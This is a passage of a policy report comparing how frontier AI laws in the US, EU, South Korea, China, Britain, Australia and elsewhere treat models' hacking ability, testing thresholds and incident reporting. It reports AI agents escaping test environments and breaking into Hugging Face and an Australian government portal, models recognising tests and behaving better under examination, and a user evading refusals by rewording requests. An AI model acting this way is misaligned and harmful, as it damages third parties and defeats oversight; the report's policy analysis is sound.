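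Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, it covers cyberattacks only if they pose an imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or severe injuries. The Commerce Department would need a federal judge's approval to suspend a model. The draft would also override state rules on disclosure, audits and incidents. In AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Requiring a judge's approval would be a useful check on a repeat of the June letter to Anthropic, but a hacking model can do a lot of damage while lawyers prepare a case.

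Voluntary measures have passed more easily in committee. In June the House Science Committee advanced the AI Security and Innovation Act (AIP, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026*, 2026), which would let companies voluntarily have their models evaluated for cybersecurity and weapons risks (House Science Committee, 2026).

### Bills in the states

Two older state bills have not become law. Michigan's H.B. 4668, from June 2025, would require the largest developers to write and follow a protocol for managing "critical risks" and to hire an outside auditor every year. Massachusetts S. 2630 combines safety duties for developers of advanced models with support for the state's AI industry. Both would rely heavily on protocols that companies write themselves, so developers would keep most of their current freedom to decide how thoroughly to test their models for hacking ability.

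No state bill introduced since the July incidents appears to name cyber capability, partly because many legislatures had already finished for the year. California's legislature ended its session on 31 August and begins the next on 7 December. Newsom issued an executive order in September that directs officials to explore an AI kill switch, Mills reports. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that required one.

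### The same attacks under three bills

The three bills that deal with hacking most fully would treat the same attack quite differently.

| Case | SB 1047 | FRONTIER Act | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person directs a model through an attack that does $2 billion in damage | Covered if the target is critical infrastructure | Covered if the model helps develop or release a "cyber weapon" | NSA tests for the ability before release |
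| A model attacks without supervision and does $200 million in damage | Too little damage | Too little damage, but reportable if the developer lost control | NSA tests for the ability before release |
| An unreleased model breaks out of a test, as in July | Reportable if it raised the risk of critical harm | Reportable within 72 hours | Not covered, unless the NSA already has the model |

SB 1047 had the clearest wording on attacks that people direct, but it would have protected only critical infrastructure. The FRONTIER Act would protect any target if a court read "cyber weapon" broadly. It would also do the most for incident reporting. The American AI Security Act would fill the largest gap in the state laws, which require a model to be tested for hacking ability only if its developer has promised to do so.

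None of these bills expressly requires a company to seal its test environment properly or monitor its models during testing. OpenAI's proposal for strengthening SB 53 would at least require monitoring.

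## What have other countries enacted?

Outside the EU and the United States, South Korea has gone furthest. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce their models' risks. But the duty is general and doesn't mention hacking, and the government is mostly withholding fines for at least the first year. China, Japan and Vietnam also have AI laws, which deal mainly with content, industry growth and sensitive uses of AI. Britain promised binding rules for frontier developers in 2024 and still has none. Australia announced its own plan in November 2026, after an OpenAI model broke into a government website.

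### South Korea's AI Basic Act

Most of South Korea's AI Basic Act promotes the AI industry. The official English list of its articles, published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), includes support for start-ups, data centres and the training of AI professionals. The duties on companies are in a single chapter. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides them into three tracks: transparency for generative AI, safety for frontier models, and wider duties for "high-impact" AI.

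CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, an English translation of the act, shows that the label "high-impact AI" depends on where people use a system. The areas include energy supply, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear facilities, loan decisions and school assessments. The label has little to do with hacking. A program that helps to run a power station counts, but a model that a criminal uses to attack the station probably would not, because it is not being used to supply energy.

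Hacking could come under Article 32, on AI safety. It applies only if an AI meets three conditions, which 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, an article on the news site ZDNet Korea, takes from the government's enforcement decree:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations, the same figure that the US state laws use;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
- it could have a widespread and serious effect on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

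Shorter accounts tend to mention only the first condition. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), for example, describes systems above the compute threshold as "high-performance AI" with safety obligations. The third condition matters most for cyber offence because it concerns harm instead of size. A model that can shut down hospital networks would surely meet it. One that is only good at stealing company data might too if the effect were widespread, since South Korea's constitution counts privacy and property among fundamental rights.

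The developer of a model that meets all three conditions must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its life, and set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents. Article 32(2) requires the developer to submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT (Future of Privacy Forum, *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table*, 2025). The US state laws require developers to follow their own plans, but impose no equivalent general duty to reduce risk.

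A regulator could therefore argue that a developer who never tested a frontier model's hacking ability has failed to identify an obvious risk. But the argument depends on interpreting general wording to include hacking, since neither the act nor the three conditions in the decree refer to cyberattacks by a model. The ministry's guidelines on the safety duty are not binding. Korean law has no equivalent of the EU Code's provisions on cyber offence, which name it as a risk and set requirements for testers, time and computing power.

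#### The draft notice on incidents

In August 2026 the ministry was consulting on a binding notice that would make Article 32 more specific. The fullest English account comes from a critic, BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the draft, a safety incident is an AI malfunction or similar failure that seriously harms public safety or causes actual harm to someone's life, body or fundamental rights. The company would have to report an incident within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. It would then have to report on its first response within seven days of that, and on the cause, the damage and its plan to prevent a repeat within 15 days.

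OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Under the draft notice, its first report would have been due on 21 July. If it had filed then, the later reports would have been due on 28 July and 5 August. The first deadline is the shortest of any frontier rule, and the draft doesn't require an incident to cause 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage before it must be reported.

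It isn't clear that the draft would have covered the attack, though. Agents that leave a test environment and enter another company's servers are a good example of a malfunction, and stealing data could infringe someone's rights. But the act applies to foreign companies when their systems may affect users in South Korea, as Eichen explains, and a prototype that nobody there can use may not meet that condition. The draft fits misuse even less well, because a model that writes ransomware when a criminal asks for it hasn't malfunctioned.

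BSA wants the ministry to postpone the notice until a wider review of the act is finished. It also wants the reporting duty limited to serious harms, such as death or major property damage. It argues that under a broader duty, companies might assess fewer risks to have fewer incidents to report. This argument looks weak because the draft's definition of a risk doesn't depend on whether the company had assessed it.

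Its objection about modified models is better. The draft counts fine-tuning towards the threshold, and a company that pushes a model over the line by a "substantial modification" takes on all the duties. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25 of its own:

9 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26 operations

The second company would then have to assess risks from the original training, which it had no part in and may know little about. But a gang that removes the refusals from a smaller model needs very little computing power, so it would stay far below the threshold.

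#### Fines and the grace period

The penalties are small. Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation* reports that fines are capped at 30 million won (roughly $20,000) and that officials issue corrective orders first. A company that neglects Article 32 would normally be fined only if it disobeyed such an order. The order and the publicity matter much more to a frontier developer than the fine.

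For now, even that is unlikely. According to the International Trade Administration, the US agency that advises exporters, the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. The safety duty is in force in December 2026, but a company that failed to test a model for hacking is unlikely to be investigated or fined unless serious harm results.

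#### Bills to amend the act

Members of South Korea's National Assembly proposed nine amendments to the act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026), a report on the Korean news site iNews24. One of them, from Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party and nine others, would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the current act lacks a proper system for managing such models and responding to the cyber threats they create. Although they are arguing for their own bill, their claim is consistent with the text of the act.

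A bill from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party would require companies to set the limits of an agent's authority in advance and manage the security risks of connecting it to outside systems. Such a rule is more relevant to the July incidents than most frontier laws, because it concerns what an agent can access. The ministry's review has also turned to agents. In September, 이 (2026) reported in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다* that a working group had begun to draft amendments.

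### China

China has regulated generative AI for longer than any of these countries. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. They prohibit content that incites subversion, promotes terrorism or spreads false information, among other things. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. In practice, officials review the main chatbots before launch, which is a stronger control than any in the American laws.

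The review is mostly about what a model will say. Providers prepare for it using a 2024 technical document, the Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services, which requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions on subjects such as terrorism, subversion and discrimination. The document also directs providers to pay attention to the risk that people will use generative AI to write malicious software, but it sets no test for that risk. A model that refuses the forbidden questions could therefore pass even if it is highly capable of hacking.

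One duty in the 2023 measures does cover hacking without naming it. A provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activities must act, for example by restricting or cutting off the account, and report the matter to the authorities. Breaking into a computer is illegal, so the duty applies if a Chinese company notices a customer using its service to attack a bank. The duty begins only when the provider discovers the misuse, and it doesn't require the provider to find out beforehand how much its model could help a hacker.

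The measures also exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. They would not cover a research prototype under test or a model that a company uses only internally. They might also not cover a model, such as Claude Mythos Preview, that is released only to a few chosen partners.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new article on AI commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening the monitoring and assessment of risks, but places no specific duties on developers. The amendments also raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for organisations that commit the most serious failures to protect their networks.

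In China, a standards committee and the national cyber emergency centre published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. It recommends measures against the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and against loss of human control. The framework is guidance, so developers are not legally required to follow it.

China does not appear to have turned any of this into a binding rule on dangerous capabilities during 2026. Its new AI rules still concern content. For example, Simmons & Simmons reports that in May the internet regulator announced that people who upload short videos must choose from six labels, including one for AI-generated material. Platforms that fail to enforce the labels face penalties. The lack of a binding rule on dangerous capabilities matters outside China because Chinese companies publish the strongest models with downloadable weights.

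### Japan and Vietnam

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it has been fully in force since September of that year. The act is meant to encourage AI research and use. It created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and required the government to write a national plan for AI. Its basic principles state that improper use of AI could assist crime, leak personal information or infringe copyright, and the crimes presumably include hacking.

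Japan's act requires companies that develop or use AI to cooperate with the government's measures. The government can study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give guidance and advice, but the act sets no fines for companies that don't follow the guidance or advice. The act has no compute threshold and doesn't require testing or incident reports, so officials would have to rely on persuasion if a developer was about to release a dangerous model.

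Vietnam's AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, is closer to the European approach. It sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. High-risk systems are those that could significantly harm life, health, people's rights or national security. Providers must check that these systems meet the legal requirements before they go into use. Medium-risk systems are mostly those that might mislead people who don't realise they are dealing with AI, so this category is about transparency.

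The law forbids using AI to break other laws, which would include hacking, but this adds little because unauthorised access was already a crime in Vietnam. The duty to deal with serious incidents is more interesting, because the law defines them to include significant harm to cybersecurity and disruption of information systems important to national security. A model that broke into a ministry could therefore cause a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt.

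As in South Korea, though, the duties before release under Vietnam's law depend on a general category. A model's hacking ability could count as a national-security risk, but the law does not appear to set a threshold for that ability or prescribe any test of it. Systems that were already in use when the law took effect have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 if they are used in health, education or finance, so the main requirements do not yet apply to much of the AI now on the Vietnamese market.

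### The United Kingdom's missing law

Labour's manifesto for the UK general election of 2024 promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government repeated the idea that July in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation. The law would have applied to those companies and almost no other developers or users of AI. Ministers then repeatedly postponed the bill.

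The emphasis had changed by the King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which included one AI measure, the Regulating for Growth Bill. The bill would let regulators temporarily relax some rules so that companies can try out AI systems under supervision. The government proposed this after Mythos Preview had shown what frontier models could do to operating systems and browsers. Simmons & Simmons reads the bill as a continued preference for existing law and sector regulators over a comprehensive AI statute.

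Two days later, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury published a joint statement on this danger. They called frontier models a "step change" in capability and warned that the models can find and exploit flaws faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale than before. No British law deals with the subject as directly as this statement does.

But the statement is addressed to banks, insurers and other regulated firms, as possible victims of an attack. It says they should repair flaws more quickly, watch their suppliers more closely, limit access to their systems and be ready to recover from an attack. It also says their boards should know enough about frontier AI to oversee this work. The regulators supervise these firms and can put pressure on any that ignore them. They have no such power over Anthropic or OpenAI, and the statement contains no recommendations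 for either company.

#### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the UK government introduced in November 2025, sounds the most relevant. It updates 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services, such as energy, water and transport, to protect their networks. The bill extends these duties to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and allows regulators to designate critical suppliers. An organisation that suffers a significant incident must send an initial notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. The maximum fine is £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

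A data centre used to train a frontier model could come under the bill, and its operator would then have to protect it against intruders, which is a form of model security. The bill does not address what the model can do to other people's networks.

#### Testing without legal powers

Britain's main contribution to controlling cyber offence is the AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before release. Its tests of Mythos Preview gave the public some of the best evidence about that model. In October the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute has expertise that few regulators can match, but it needs a developer's permission to test a model, and the developer can ignore the results.

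A British parliamentary committee on business and science has called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises the committee's report, *Guardrails for Growth*. The committee found that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. It listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including no legal power to access models, no compulsory incident reporting, and insufficient controls on testing and containment.

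The committee would keep the institute as a technical adviser and give a separate regulator the legal power to delay a release or pause dangerous training and testing. This power would cover unreleased prototypes, which are difficult to regulate under the EU's AI Act. Companies may share more with testers who cannot fine them, but the regulator would need enough expertise of its own to know when to act on the institute's advice.

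The government has so far preferred smaller steps. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced a package of measures on 12 October. Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026) reports that the package included planned changes to legislation and a new incident response. Around the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how they manage risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. These are requests, and more than two years after the manifesto, the companies it was aimed at still have no duty under a British AI statute to test for hacking or to reply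 to the institute.

### Australia after the health website break-in

Until this autumn, Australia relied on voluntary standards and guidance instead of a general AI law, as Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes. An attack on the government prompted the change. In June 2026, an OpenAI prototype got round its restrictions and entered a part of a government health statistics portal that held private files. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, when it sent a message to a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

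On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would legislate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six planned duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate there. They would have to keep security controls in place throughout development and use, manage serious risks, let outsiders evaluate their models, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks, and keep up with new standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties".

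It is largely unclear how the plan would apply to hacking, because there is no draft bill and the government has not defined a frontier company, a serious risk or an incident. A review of the June break-in, released on the same day as the plan, recommends that the government consider compulsory reports, with deadlines, of "agentic cyber incidents" and of models that behave against their developers' wishes. The government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, which gives a better idea of its intentions. If the statute keeps the review's wording, Australian law would refer explicitly to the kind of attack that OpenAI's agents carried out. The American state laws cover such an attack only when it causes a catastrophe or meets some other narrow condition.

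A parliamentary committee added 46 recommendations in November. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), it suggests placing independent evaluators inside the laboratories with "employee-like access" and accepting evaluations by partner institutes abroad when a company trains its models elsewhere. Evaluators with such access could watch a hacking test while it runs. The committee also wants to stop regulators from penalising a company based on what it reports about possible unauthorised activity, though they could still investigate independently. This would encourage early reports, which Australia has good reason to want after OpenAI's three months of silence, but it might also make some misconduct harder to punish.

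The government expects to publish draft laws early in 2027, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's digest *Australia passes its Digital Duty of Care law* (2026). The Digital Duty of Care law has already passed but takes effect only in late 2027. It requires online services, including AI chatbots, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks of harm, with fines of up to 5% of global turnover. The law concerns the safety of people who use online services, so it would be a considerable stretch to apply it to harm to a third party, such as a bank robbed with a chatbot's help.

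### Canada, India, Singapore and Brazil

Canada's proposed general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have regulated "high-impact" systems, but the bill containing it died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Canada does not appear to have passed any binding rule on frontier models since. It has an AI safety institute and a 2023 voluntary code that developers of advanced generative AI can sign.

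India published AI governance guidelines in November 2025 to encourage responsible use (Hill, 2025). They create no new legal duties, but India does have binding rules on labelling artificial images and videos. Its cybersecurity agency also requires organisations to report many kinds of cyber incident, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. Attacks *by* AI systems are not a separate category, so a victim would report one like any other intrusion, perhaps without knowing that a model carried it out.

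Singapore has preferred detailed guidance to legislation. It published voluntary governance frameworks for generative AI in 2024 and for AI agents in January 2026. The agent framework recommends limiting what an agent can access and keeping people responsible for it, both of which are sensible for hacking tests. Singapore's Cybersecurity Act binds the owners of critical systems.

Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill, Bill 2338/2023, in December 2024, and it has been before the Chamber of Deputies since. The bill would ban some uses of AI, regulate others as high-risk, and add duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Fines could reach 50 million reais (about $9 million) or 2% of a company's Brazilian revenue. Like the EU's AI Act, the bill would cover hacking only if it counted as a systemic risk. The EU's Code of Practice classifies it as one, but Brazil has no counterpart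 to the Code.

### Where general cyber law stops

All of these countries punish hacking and most regulate the security of important networks, whether or not they have an AI statute. To see what each kind of law covers, and whether together they are enough, suppose a criminal subscribes to a general-purpose model and uses it to find a flaw in a British water company's control system and shut down its pumps.

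The criminal has broken the Computer Misuse Act and could go to prison for life if people come to serious harm. The water company was required to take appropriate measures to protect its network, and it must report a significant incident to its regulator. It could be fined if its defences were poor.

The model's developer has probably done nothing illegal. Neither law required it to test whether the model could attack a control system, to train the model to refuse, or to check who its customers were. If the developer learns of the attack from its own logs, neither law requires it to tell the water company.

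The nearest thing to a rule for developers is the offence of supplying hacking tools. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, it is a crime to supply an "article", which includes a computer program, while believing that it is likely to be used to commit a computer offence. This could in principle apply to a model, but almost everybody who uses a general-purpose model does so lawfully, and a prosecutor would have to prove what the company believed. As a side effect, the offence exposes careful developers to greater legal risk, because a company that tests its model thoroughly and finds that it hacks well has more reason to expect misuse than a company that never tested it.

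Other countries draw this offence more narrowly. The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada and Japan have joined, targets tools designed or adapted "primarily" for committing such crimes. China's Cybersecurity Law prohibits supplying programs made specifically for intrusion. Either rule might well cover someone who fine-tunes a model to write ransomware and sells it to criminals, but neither would cover a general-purpose frontier model, even one that is better at hacking.

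Computer-crime law is even harder to apply when a model attacks on its own and nobody intended the attack. The Australian review recommends considering criminal law reform for cases of serious misconduct, which suggests the government is not confident that its existing offences would cover a company whose AI agents break into a government website.

Infrastructure-security law applies before an attack and regardless of anyone's intent, but it puts the burden on the defenders, however many there are. The Straits Times reported that governments and companies around the world took websites offline on 22 October 2026 because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web runs on. Shutting down a vulnerable site until it is repaired is what these laws are meant to achieve. But thousands of organisations had to do so at once, including many with no security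 staff, whereas only a few companies build models that can find such flaws.

In May 2026 cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States issued joint guidance on AI agents, which Simmons & Simmons notes is not binding. The agencies warned that agents may act unexpectedly, find unintended shortcuts or develop abilities that nobody anticipated. They advised organisations that adopt agents to give them as little access as possible and to require human approval for important actions. Following this advice does not rule out an attack by somebody else's agent.

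Reporting duties have a similar gap, because they usually fall on the victim, who can report only what it has noticed. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached about its models' break-ins had noticed them. Australia's government heard about the June intrusion from OpenAI, three months late. In each case the developer had records showing what had happened, but general cyber law did not require it to look at them.

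## Should the law single out cyber capability?

Frontier AI laws mention hacking alongside weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but hacking is much easier to measure than either. An exploit either works or fails, and a tester can find out which by running it on a practice network, without hurting anyone. That is a good reason to give hacking its own rule. People who accept this can still disagree about how much the state should prescribe, which models the rule should cover, and whether it would hurt defenders more than attackers.

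### Disclosure or mandates

John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank that favours free markets, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Hacking is a good example, because models went from solving none of the AI Security Institute's expert exercises to solving most of them within about a year. A law that had used those exercises as its danger threshold in early 2025 would have covered no models at first and the leading ones soon afterwards.

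Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, accepts in *Be It Enacted* that frontier models can give attackers meaningful help. But he thinks government rules on how developers should reduce the danger would probably cause more problems than they solve. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, praises SB 53 for leaving room to experiment while giving the state the data it needs.

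*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* supplies much of the reasoning behind this approach. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules based on thin evidence may turn out to be useless, but waiting for solid evidence may leave it too late to act. In June 2025 the report listed AI-enabled hacking among the risks for which evidence was growing but still unclear. It recommended rules that make companies produce evidence, and argued that these would add little burden because companies already gather much of the information for their own use.

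Much of that evidence now exists for hacking. Singer and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that models had found and exploited previously unknown flaws and got into outside databases, and that such risks were no longer hypothetical. Uncertainty is therefore a weaker reason to hold back from legislating on hacking than it was in 2025, though it's still unclear which safeguards work best.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal standard. SB 53 doesn't require a company to act if it discovers that a model already on sale poses a substantial catastrophic risk. A company could even publish a framework explaining that it does almost nothing because it considers the dangers unimportant. ARI wants a federal agency that can set minimum standards, change which models and incidents the law covers, and act in an emergency. California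 can amend a weak law the following year, but Congress might take many years to do the same.

ARI cited New York's RAISE Act as an example of a better law. At the time, the bill would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, but New York has since replaced that text with one much closer to California's. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where the heaviest proposals failed and the lighter ones became law. This is evidence of what legislatures will pass, but those laws may still be too weak.

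The two camps disagree less than they seem to, since both regard disclosure as a first step. The July attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence that California needs to go beyond SB 53. A disclosure law is meant to give officials evidence, yet California decided that OpenAI did not have to report one of the most informative incidents of the year. The California Report had advised starting with a narrow set of reportable harms, so that officials would not be overwhelmed with reports, and then widening it as they learned more. California has so far not widened it. Doing so would improve the disclosure rule, so the attack doesn't by itself prove that the state must dictate safeguards.

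Some opponents of mandates doubt that anyone could check compliance. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objects that no infrastructure exists, in Illinois or elsewhere, for credible audits of frontier developers. The objection has some merit, because few outsiders can properly test a frontier model's hacking ability. But METR and Redwood Research reconstructed much of the July attack within weeks, and Illinois has given auditors until 2028 to prepare.

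Ball objects to rules on mitigation, and the objection is much weaker against a duty to test. A legislature could require every frontier developer to test its models for hacking ability, with enough time and computing power to get a realistic result, and leave the choice of safeguards to the company. The EU's Code of Practice already sets conditions for testing while letting companies define their own risk tiers. Requiring tests but not specific safeguards looks like the most defensible middle course for cyber offence, because the tests exist and the laws of three states don't require anyone to run them.

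Comparing how the same company behaves under different rules would show who is right. If OpenAI or Google tests the models it uses only inside the United States as thoroughly as the ones it sells in Europe, a mandate adds little to what companies do anyway. If the tests become shorter or disappear where the Code doesn't apply, ARI has the better case. Much of this information is in confidential reports to the AI Office and the states, though Illinois's audits will make some of it public.

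### Compute or tested capability

A law about hacking would ideally cover the models that hack well. The California Report recommends choosing a threshold that matches the law's purpose, and gives the example of a model's score on a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities. It also considers how early a model's value on the chosen measure can be known, whether experts agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. Training compute can be known much earlier than a benchmark score.

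Training compute is a poor guide to a model's hacking ability, though. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, lists 33 models that it believes exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. One is GPT-4, released in 2023, two years before any model could complete an expert-level hacking exercise. Three others generate video and can't hack.

How long a model is allowed to work also matters. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a Lyptus Research test that measured models by how long the hacking tasks they can handle would take a human. With the same training compute, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of 3.1 hours when given two million tokens and 10.5 hours when given ten million.

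The number of models above each threshold is also growing quickly.

| Threshold | Models above it on Epoch AI's list, which ends in mid-2025 | Expected growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations (EU) | 33 | Hundreds within a few years |
| 10^26 operations (US states) | 2 | About 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030 |

The two models above 10^26 are xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but the list gives no figure for several others, including OpenAI's o3, so the true number may have been higher. In July 2026, Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* still counted only "a handful" and cited the forecasts for 2027 and 2030. Epoch AI also projects more than 200 by 2030 and warns that such growth could make 10^26 hard to use as a regulatory threshold after a few years.

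The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had the same worry about the EU's threshold. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. They suggested that the Commission change the threshold, give companies a quick way to contest their classification, or explore thresholds that account for capability. The Commission could also announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. Otherwise, rules written for a dozen companies would apply to hundreds of models and leave a small AI Office little time for each.

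Critics of SB 1047 feared that a fixed compute threshold would capture routine development and miss smaller models that became dangerous through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). For hacking, missing a dangerous model is the more serious error. California's legislature accepted part of the critics' argument when it passed SB 53, acknowledging in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

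Outsiders can check training compute only roughly. When a developer keeps its figures private, Epoch AI often has to estimate them from benchmark scores, and in tests on models with known figures, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimates that Claude Opus 4 probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, a range that includes the state threshold. An official relying on this estimate alone could not have known whether the state laws covered the model. The California Report warns, based on New York's experience with an earlier AI law, that many companies will decide a law doesn't apply to them if the decision is theirs alone.

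A capability threshold would deal with the small, skilled model and with the large one that can't hack. But the result depends heavily on how testers count. Some organisations report how often a model succeeds on a single attempt, while OpenAI reports some of its results as success in at least one of 16 attempts. If a model succeeds 10% of the time and each attempt is independent, its score on the second measure is:

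1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 0.81

The same model would score 10% or 81% depending on the number of attempts allowed, so a law that set the threshold at 50% without specifying that number would leave it unclear whether the model met it. Allowing sixteen attempts is arguably the better measure of danger, since an attacker can usually try again.

Testers also need the right version of the model and a test that is hard enough. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that an early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better. Many benchmarks couldn't show the difference because both models were close to the maximum score. A statute that named a benchmark would soon have this problem, so an agency would need the power to replace the test.

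Models can also often recognise a test, according to evidence cited in the California Report. A model might therefore behave better under examination than it does later, leading officials to underestimate it. Models can also mistake a real setting for a test, as the Claude model did when it concluded that a real company was a simulation. Testers can reduce the problem by using realistic networks and by fine-tuning the model to perform as well as it can, but they can't be sure they have eliminated it.

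The NSA's tests under the June 2026 order are classified, so developers can't work out in advance where the threshold lies, and outsiders can't tell whether the agency applies it evenly. There are decent reasons to keep the test exercises secret, since published ones end up in training data and could teach attackers something. But the government could describe in general terms what level of ability counts as dangerous without revealing any of the exercises.

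Using compute as a first filter, as the California Report suggests, works only if no model below the filter hacks nearly as well as those above it. Anthropic found that its small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit code as Fable 5, which suggests this may not hold, though the finding concerns a single exploit. Settling the question would require running the same hard tests on models of many sizes, with equal tools, tokens and attempts. The 10^26 threshold would be adequate for a few more years if small models stayed well behind, but if some came close to the frontier, the law would need to require testing regardless of size.

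### A skill that defenders need too

Epoch AI's Mythos review distinguishes finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit that uses it to crash the program or take control, though people tend to call both hacking. An attacker needs to do both, while a defender mainly needs to find the flaw and repair it.

The group combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploits, into one index to measure how unusual Mythos Preview was. It then compared the model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

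Epoch AI found it much harder to tell whether Mythos had improved as much at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos's ability may not account for the whole increase, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for moving data over the internet, had already used other AI tools on their code. Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

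The clearest improvement was therefore in writing exploits, a skill that attackers need more than defenders do. But a law that restricted exploits and left the search for flaws alone would also restrict defenders, who write exploits to prove that suspected flaws are real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos raises relatively few false alarms, which saves defenders a great deal of time.

A model also can't easily identify who is using it. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young man in Addis Ababa with limited skills who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. Uren concludes that only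 the user's intent separates an attack from legitimate security work.

If he is right, a law that requires refusals will either stop too little misuse or obstruct the people who protect networks. Checking who the customer is should work better, at least for the strongest models. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Project Glasswing as a "differential access program", in which chosen defenders get a model before others do. This lets defenders repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. The paper also calls on governments to treat models like Mythos as an urgent national security matter.

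The drawback of giving defenders early access is that someone has to choose them. Anthropic began with companies such as Apple and Microsoft, which already have some of the best security staff, while a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program might wait months. General release with strict filters reaches them at once, and the developer learns sooner how people try to get round the filters. But the filters also block legitimate security work, as happened when Fable 5 returned in July.

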